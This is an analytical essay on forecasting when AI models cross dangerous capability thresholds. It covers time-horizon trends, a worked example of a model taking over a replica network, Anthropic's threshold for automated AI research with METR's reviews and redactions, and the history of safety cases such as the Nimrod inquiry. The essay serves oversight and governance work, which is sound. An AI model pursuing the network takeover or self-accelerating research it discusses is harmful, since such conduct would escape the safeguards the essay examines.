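A forecaster who records a prediction before the result is known cannot later adjust it to fit. In January 2026, Cotra recorded a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra guessed that the year-end time horizon would be above 100 hours. In November, METR used new tasks and estimated recent models' time horizons at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low and, with a few weeks of the year left, the revised guess looks high. A forecaster who has just been surprised may overcorrect, and readers can see that too when the forecasts are written down.

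Forecasts of more distant events have also moved earlier, although nobody can score them yet. Sarma and colleagues report that the experts' median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between one large survey and the next. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for artificial general intelligence fell from 50 years to five, even under definitions that require some ability with robots. These revisions show that forecasters came to think their previous dates were too late, but they don't show that the new dates are right.

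Together with the failed back-test, these revisions give a company good reason to move its own forecasts earlier. It is less clear how much earlier, because the same recent acceleration may have caused both the revisions and the failure. COVID-19 forecasters also consistently predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising, and raising their later forecasts to compensate would have made the errors even larger once deaths began to fall.

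Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* provides a check closer to a dangerous ability. The research group, which tracks AI progress, combined hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A seven-month surprise would use up all the lead time for the six-month safeguard in the worked example. The result also depends on which version of Mythos Preview counts, because an early internal version was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to selected organisations. A company's definition of a crossing should specify beforehand which version counts.

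Intermediate scores accumulate slowly. Suppose a company forecasts its best model's time horizon every month, with 90% intervals, and after a year at least nine of the 12 intervals contain the result. A forecaster whose intervals contain the result only 80% of the time would do that well about 79% of the time if each month were an independent test. Months in the same trend are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still. The Forecast Hub, by contrast, could compare models on hundreds of thousands of separate predictions.

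These scores also test only part of the argument. In the worked example, they test claim 4, that the trend will not speed up too much, but not claim 2, that no model will be able to take over the network while its time horizon is below 64 hours. To test claim 2, the company would also have to predict how far each new model will get on the replica network and score those predictions separately.

### Agreement between methods

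If different methods give the same date, that date is less likely to be the result of a mistake in one of them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* repeats the time-horizon calculation with another benchmark, different kinds of task and a language model's estimates of how long people would take. It finds a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026, and calls this fairly consistent with METR's doubling time of seven months. METR's figure for models since 2023 is closer, at 131 days (about 4.3 months) on the new suite. This is good evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create the exponential growth. It is less reassuring for a start date, because over the 3.4 doublings in an earlier example, doubling times of five and seven months give crossing dates almost seven months apart.

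METR found that time horizons in other kinds of work grow exponentially at rates similar to those in software, but that their lengths are very different. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A company that uses the doubling time from software to forecast capabilities in biology therefore cannot assume that the starting time horizon is also the same.

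Forecasting methods can also share an error. The COVID-19 ensemble worked because many of its members' errors cancelled out, but when nearly all the members' forecasts were too low, the ensemble's forecast was too low as well. AI forecasts could fail in the same way. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, but they warn that all these methods have significant limitations.

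When forecasts disagree, it matters how they are combined. If one method puts the crossing in 2027 and another in 2029, each with 90% confidence, averaging the dates gives 2028, which is unlikely under either method. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 2027 and 2029 a chance of roughly 45% each. Howerton and colleagues preferred to average probabilities because they regarded the models as different hypotheses about the world. A company choosing when to start a safeguard should probably do the same, because the earlier date might be right and an average date would hide that possibility.

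### Rules fixed in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what result would make it abandon a forecast. This stops people from explaining away a bad result, though it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. Howerton and colleagues had to choose in hindsight which weeks counted as a fair test, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured the scenario projections.

Suppose that in March 2025 a company had adopted the seven-month trend and promised to revise it if any new model had a time horizon more than twice as long as expected. On the suite METR was using then, GPT-5's time horizon in August was 138 minutes, 1.5 times the expected 92, so it would not have triggered a revision. Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes when METR added it in December, more than twice the expected 137. It would have triggered a revision about two months before Opus 4.6 arrived.

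On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, compared with an expected 98. If METR had already had this better set of tasks, the same rule would have triggered a revision in August, four months sooner. How quickly the rule can trigger a revision depends on how soon adequate measurements are available.

### Forecasting when small models gain an ability

The strictest recent use of such rules was on much smaller models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to predict B after A when "A B" has appeared earlier in the text. Small language models acquire this ability quite suddenly during training. Before they do, part of the network starts attending to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), which Howe used as the warning sign.

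Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings and different random starting points. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as they showed the warning sign (a rank correlation of 0.977). The sign typically appeared 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training needed. A rule based on ordinary training error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

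Howe then finalized the rule, published it, and trained new models to test it. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning sign. This was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The rule failed in further experiments, where halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and the ability. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the warning sign usually appeared after about 84% of the training steps it took to reach the ability. A new rule based on that proportion was correct in all five fresh runs.

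The tests for false alarms may be the most useful part for AI companies. Howe built 33 runs in which induction could not develop. The warning sign did not appear in most of them, but it appeared in all ten that used an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Requiring a second sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. A company that has only studied models that became dangerous could not discover this kind of problem.

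Howe acknowledges that the study covered only one ability, in tiny models and artificial languages, and relied on a precursor that researchers already understood. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no similar runs to calibrate on. A warning may also come too late for some responses. If the same proportion held for a large model that gained a dangerous ability on day 100 of its training, the warning would come on day 84. That would leave 16 days, which is enough time to pause the training run but not to build a safeguard that takes six months.

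### Deep disposal of nuclear waste

Engineers who plan deep disposal of nuclear waste write safety cases knowing that they will never see the outcome. They intend to bury spent fuel in sealed metal canisters several hundred metres underground. The fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and regulators expect safety cases to cover periods from 10,000 to a million years.

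Laboratory tests are far too short for that, so engineers study places where similar processes have already occurred naturally. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich uranium deposit surrounded by clay has lain more than 400 metres underground for over a billion years and leaves no radioactive trace at the surface. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained natural nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago, and the plutonium and many of the other products stayed close to where they formed. For shorter periods, a bronze cannon from a Swedish warship that sank in 1676 shows how slowly a copper-rich metal can corrode in clay.

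These natural analogues are a biased sample, because deposits that groundwater dissolved long ago are no longer there to study. The surviving deposits show that rock and clay can isolate radioactive material for a very long time, but not that a particular site will. Engineers therefore combine evidence from analogues with corrosion experiments, measurements of the groundwater's age, and calculations of what would escape if a canister failed. These lines of evidence can be wrong for different reasons, whereas several AI forecasts depend on the same estimates of how long tasks take people.

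Critics can still affect the result. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until doubts about the corrosion of its copper canisters were resolved. The company responsible submitted more evidence, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

Countries also approve repositories in stages. Finland's parliament endorsed its repository in principle in 2001, the government allowed construction in 2015, and putting spent fuel into it requires a separate operating licence. Engineers could use what they learned from digging the tunnels to improve the safety case before the next decision. AI companies can also divide their safeguards work into stages, but they have much less time between them. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 14 years between Finland's first two approvals would cover more than 46 doublings.

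The deeper difference is in the physics. The amount of plutonium left after time t is:

amount left = starting amount × 2^(−t ÷ half-life)

Apart from the minus sign, this is the formula for extrapolating a time horizon. But the half-life is a fixed property of the atomic nucleus, and physicists have measured it precisely. The doubling time in an AI forecast depends on what companies spend, which chips they can buy and what their researchers discover, and any of those can change within a year. The waste also becomes easier to manage with time, because only about a thousandth of the plutonium remains after ten half-lives, whereas an AI company that waits is likely to face more capable models.

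No one can use physics to predict whether someone will drill into a nuclear waste repository in 5,000 years. Engineers usually assume that someone will, rather than rely on a forecast. They choose a few standard scenarios and calculate how much radiation people would receive. AI progress also depends on what people decide, so a company could similarly assume that a model will cross the dangerous capability threshold next month, and work out which safeguards would be ready and what an attacker could still do.

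## A test case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic came close to making that assumption about one of its own capability thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI development. In a filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

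The judgement also affects other forecasts. In the earlier examples, the company had to defend its assumption about the doubling time. A company that crosses this threshold expects its rate of progress to double, which would cut a doubling time of four months to two and bring every other crossing date forward.

### What the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

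- Anthropic can "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its compute each year and also triples the efficiency of its algorithms, for a 9-fold yearly gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in one year. For any multiple k of the baseline rate:

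gain in one year = (baseline yearly gain)^k

At 1.9 times the baseline rate, the gain in this example would be about 65-fold.

Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The higher baseline therefore determines the threshold. If Anthropic would expect a gain of 10 points a year on some index but once sustained 12, progress would have to reach 24 points a year.

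The policy does not set a date by which the expected doubling must arrive, or a minimum probability, so Anthropic could "expect" a doubling next spring or in five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing Anthropic's judgements from different months has to check which wording applied. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new version harder to parse but acceptable.

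### The February report and METR's objections

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. People also judge their own productivity badly. In an earlier METR study, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

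METR's objection to the reasoning was more serious. Anthropic had argued about full automation and had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. This is an undercutting defeater because the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the survey answers were accurate.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR published the second review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The challenge therefore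 had some effect, though about three months after the report came out.

### How much more do researchers get done?

In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling due to AI. But in a March survey of its staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to give a precisely defined estimate and explain it, even if it had to redact some of the reasons.

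Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first time-horizon paper, made an estimate from public information in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa wanted to know the researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output had risen. In the simplest model:

researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

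If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The uplift hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for the rest of their work. Researchers would then spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive. They would also have much more time for everything else. In one version of the model, coding is 23 times faster and takes up only 17% of researchers' time, and the uplift is 2.75.

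Other assumptions lower the figure. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. The 1.83 figure comes from a METR trial with only ten relevant developers and much older models. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and stated at the top of the note that others at METR disagreed with its assumptions and conclusion. One reader objected that, in their experience, AI lets people test more product ideas but doesn't help them find good ones more often.

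The estimate and Anthropic's "well short" can both be right, because research also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

The table applies both formulas to the code figures that Kwa gives for three quarters, with compute held constant.

| Quarter | Increase in code per contributor | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
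|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

On this formula, research speed doubles at an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. The absolute figures are rough because they count every line of code as equally useful. The change between late 2025 and early 2026 is harder to dismiss, because AI was already writing most of the code by then and Kwa saw little sign that newer models wrote much wordier code.

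### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August risk report covered models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

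METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 11 days of progress at the baseline rate, which is far too small to measure. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.1, from which a reader would have drawn a very different conclusion. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

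METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review but did not redact the 1.97 figure, so by November, at least, it evidently did not consider the number too sensitive to publish.

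### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

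METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which is similar to Ho and colleagues' index. The estimates compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
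| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, so they may not apply to research that depends on judgement.

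METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

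The access affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading, and adding recent ones raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The investigation also surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

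### Anthropic's November statement

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

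The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner notes that this does not contradict the filing, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

The difference could still affect what Anthropic has to do. Under its policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses this threshold. When a risk report covers such a model and omits information that outsiders need to judge the risk, Anthropic must obtain a full external review. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained. A company can expect its progress to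 double without having decided which model, if any, is highly capable, so the filing does not show whether these commitments now apply.

There are good reasons to declare a threshold met on the basis of an expectation. Anthropic's filing says that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, and the company has lost time it needed for safeguards. Anthropic also had to extrapolate only a little. If the rate was already 1.9 times the baseline, an increase of about 5% would bring it to 2 times.

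Lead times support the same point. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards that works better than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set a version of this goal on 19 February and completed it on 6 October, about seven and a half months later. If it had started only after the November statement, the same work would have finished in late June 2027. The completed goal covers only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Other parts of the plan, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to check the logs for threats, may take longer.

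Because the burden of proof is on the developer, Anthropic needed stronger evidence for its August judgement ("less than a factor of 2") than for its November one ("met"). If the November judgement is premature, the main consequence is that Anthropic prepares too early. But that judgement also appeared in a document for prospective investors, who may welcome faster progress, and lawmakers may use it when deciding whether to slow AI development. Both groups have reason to want the evidence, even though the judgement is cautious.

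### A reconstruction of the November judgement

Anthropic has not published its reasoning as an assurance case. The reconstruction below draws on the policy, the filing and METR's findings, and its division into four claims is not Anthropic's. The argument has the same general form as the earlier one about a crossing date, but its top claim is that Anthropic expects to improve its models at least twice as fast as the baseline, plausibly because of automated research.

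| Claim | What outsiders can check | What rests on unpublished evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: progress without significant help from AI ran at a known rate | Scores of released models and METR's choice of period | Scores of unreleased models | The early scores were too low, or an earlier fast period had little to do with AI |
| Expected rate: future progress will be at least twice as fast | METR's published estimates, and new models once they are released | Anthropic's forecasts for future models | New models keep improving at 1.5 times the baseline rate |
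| Attribution: automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling | Published figures on code, and METR's estimate of 80% | Detailed records of compute, staffing and AI use | Most of the gain came from other changes |
| Continuation: the trend will probably lead to more acceleration | METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck | METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks | Progress stalls for lack of good ideas or of compute for experiments |

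The baseline has received too little attention. If Anthropic's models improved 20% faster in the earlier period than their scores suggest, the measured ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The policy's second baseline could also raise the threshold. METR believes that factors other than AI contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Suppose those factors alone had produced 1.3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic had sustained that rate for three generations of models. The threshold would then be 2.6 times METR's baseline, well above the measured 1.9. The 1.3 is an invented figure, but an outsider cannot rule it out without knowing which models and dates Anthropic used for each baseline.

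The claim about the expected rate is the hardest to contest. Zinner points out that the filing does not include the names of the future models, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or a date. Without a date, no result could show that the expectation was wrong. An explicit version might give a 70% probability that the index will rise at least twice as fast as the baseline between January and June 2027. Outsiders could check this that July if they had the scores.

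Attribution is easier to support because the policy requires only that it be plausible. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the baseline. AI's share would then be substantial, even though AI alone would not have doubled the rate. Kwa's estimate also supports attribution, since an uplift of 2.5 implies a research speed-up of about 1.7 under Greenblatt's formula. It is useful because it is based on code output instead of benchmark scores, but the two estimates cover different periods and measure different things.

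Outsiders know METR's conclusion about continuation but not its reasons. They might, for example, share the objection from Kwa's reader that faster coding may stop helping once researchers run out of good ideas to test. METR may have a convincing answer, but the public cannot examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Redaction as a limit on challenge

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their own AI work. This concern is serious because publishing a new training method that lets AI improve itself faster would help every competitor do the same and worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to flag. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an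 outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Within those limits, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were better than those for METR's review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, though it did not, and METR worked only from the company's internal report.

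Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence must rely on METR's expert testimony, which the UK's defence guidance ranks among the less credible kinds of support. METR is a credible witness. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion. Cotra, also at METR, read the assessment and the policy and concluded, without relying on expected progress, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

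Some redactions hide claims as well as evidence. A training method can be dangerous to publish, but a forecast of the overall rate, with a date and a probability, reveals much less about how to achieve that rate. Anthropic could publish the forecast and share the evidence only with reviewers. Under its policy, external reviewers of a risk report receive everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office has its own power to demand documents. Either route would give another critic access to the evidence, although the public would still have to take that critic's word.

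### What a case in February could have changed

If Anthropic had written its February argument as an assurance case, it would have had to claim separately that AI could not replace researchers and that AI was not yet speeding up research dangerously, in order to conclude that automated research posed very little risk. Listing the evidence beneath each claim would have shown that the survey did little to support either. METR made both points in May. A reviewer with the assurance case and the survey results could have made them before Anthropic published the report, when it was easier to correct.

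Anthropic could also have fixed the baseline in February, before it knew the results. If it had named the index, the models and the dates for both baselines, reviewers could have argued about those choices without knowing which answer each choice favoured. It could also have set a lower alert level, such as 1.5 times the baseline. In August, the company would have had to explain its response to a figure of 1.97, and it would have mattered much less whether the figure was just above or below 2.

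The case could also have named an early indicator, such as code per contributor, which rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. Anthropic could have shown reviewers that figure in April, when it was describing the acceleration as well short of a doubling. Reviewers could reasonably have questioned how much of the extra code was useful, but they would have been discussing a measured change instead of a survey.

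Even a very good case written in February could not have included the main evidence METR had in November. The faster period that METR later identified was then only about four months old. At twice the baseline rate, models would have been four months of normal progress ahead of the old trend in February and 12 months ahead by October. If measurements can easily be off by four months of progress, nobody could have reliably distinguished a real acceleration from noise in February. A case could have included that uncertainty and a date for reassessment.

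Even with a clearer argument, reviewers of the February report could only have advised the people making the decision. As of 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development. The board has to approve a report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its risks with those from other developers.

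## Whether assurance cases improve scrutiny

An assurance case written in February might have exposed the gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but this is only a plausible guess because nobody wrote one. Aviation, rail and offshore oil have used safety cases long enough to offer some evidence on whether they help people find errors, though the best-known example is a failure.

### The Nimrod safety case

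On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a safety case written with proper care would have prevented the accident.

The fire probably started when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression system. Designers had introduced these flaws in three stages between about 1969 and 1989. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

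BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's executive summary, which criticises all three. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not disclose this when it handed over the work. The duct was in both groups. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

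The safety case therefore contained written evidence of the fatal gap, and anyone who looked up the duct would have found that its assessment was unfinished. A hollow diamond, which marks an undeveloped claim in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, would not have helped people who didn't read the diagram either.

Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI company could make the same mistake if none of its models had ever crossed a threshold. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best took no part in writing the safety case, and that few of them had heard of it. Writing the case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

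Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Many were too long to use, covered minor and catastrophic hazards in the same way, and were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might be unsafe. Auditors checked compliance with the process but not the quality of the argument. Witnesses at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made much the same complaints.

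The inquiry nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases", give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them, and replace bulky files with one concise case for each type of aircraft. In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", but warned that some Goal Structuring Notation diagrams were yards long and that complexity gives false comfort.

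The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can be worse than useless if its existence persuades people that somebody else has already checked. A single disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, or whether the Nimrod would have been safer without one.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to prove a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In slides in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson writes, "There is always a way to argue that something is safe". She concludes that regulators should not certify a system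 on the basis of such an argument.

The company in the worked example is exposed to this bias because it wants to keep training models. Without intending to deceive anyone, its staff could choose the slower of two plausible doubling times, or stop elicitation once the time horizon reached a convenient 16 hours.

In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave blamed the accident on design flaws, the three organisations, and years of cuts and reorganisation. He regarded the safety case as the best chance anyone had to prevent the fire. The claim in the slides that the inquiry put the primary responsibility on the use of safety cases therefore goes too far.

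In Leveson's own method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers start instead by listing the unsafe things a system could do, then look for ways each could happen, including when every component works as intended. Leveson reports that an STPA study of a US missile defence system found so many routes to an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. The example comes from the method's inventor and doesn't compare STPA with a safety case, but a forecaster can easily borrow the idea. The company could ask its staff to suppose that a model took over the replica network on 1 April, explain how that happened, and record each credible explanation as a defeater.

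### The replies to Leveson

One way to counter confirmation bias is to have authors record defeaters, which requires them to look for reasons they might be wrong. But authors still choose which doubts to record, and can easily favor those they know how to answer. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. If so, someone other than the author must supply some of the doubts.

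In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating the UK offshore oil industry, writes that a company that wants to operate an offshore platform in the UK or Australia must submit a safety case to a regulator whose job is to challenge it. He also points out that detailed rules have the same weakness as safety cases, because a regulator who writes them is in effect promising that anyone who follows them will be safe.

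The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which could sign off the case without reading it, so independence alone is not enough. A regulator that can refuse permission has more influence than an adviser because the company loses money until it answers satisfactorily, but this works only if the regulator has staff who can follow the argument.

Wilkinson and Leveson also disagree about accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher rates. Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore safety case rules came in, so they cannot show whether the rules made a difference. Wilkinson, who helped develop those rules, accepts that major accidents are too rare, and have too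 many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Leveson, 2014), Peter Ladkin argues that the term "confirmation bias" is being used too broadly, and Leveson replies that his definition is not the one psychologists use. Ladkin also describes a separate danger for readers. When a case runs to hundreds of pages and includes mathematics they can't follow, believing it is close to an act of faith, and they may accept it because honest people obviously worked hard on it. In another message, an engineer reports no sign of systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, and adds that companies present the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. This is only one engineer's impression, but it suggests that the quality of the assessors may matter more than the format.

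### What researchers have measured

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases for NASA and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Habli and colleagues list seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, drawn from a later study, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). The claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer, but none is that readers find more errors. The study's evidence came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods.

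Other studies of opinion have the same limitation. A 2003 review for the UK's safety regulator, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that offshore safety cases helped companies identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the expense. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on interviews with nine practitioners. Practitioners know things that outsiders don't, but they may misjudge their own work, as the developers in METR's study did when they believed that AI had made them faster.

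A more direct test is to look for mistakes in finished cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found that fallacies were common enough to matter and followed recurring themes. In a later version with the same title, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues explain that removing such fallacies is essential because they can undermine a system's safety claims.

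This result can count for or against assurance cases. People who wrote safety cases still reasoned badly, but having the argument on paper may have helped Greenwell and colleagues find the mistakes. To separate the two effects, someone would have to examine ordinary technical reports on the same systems, which might contain as many fallacies in a form that is harder to spot.

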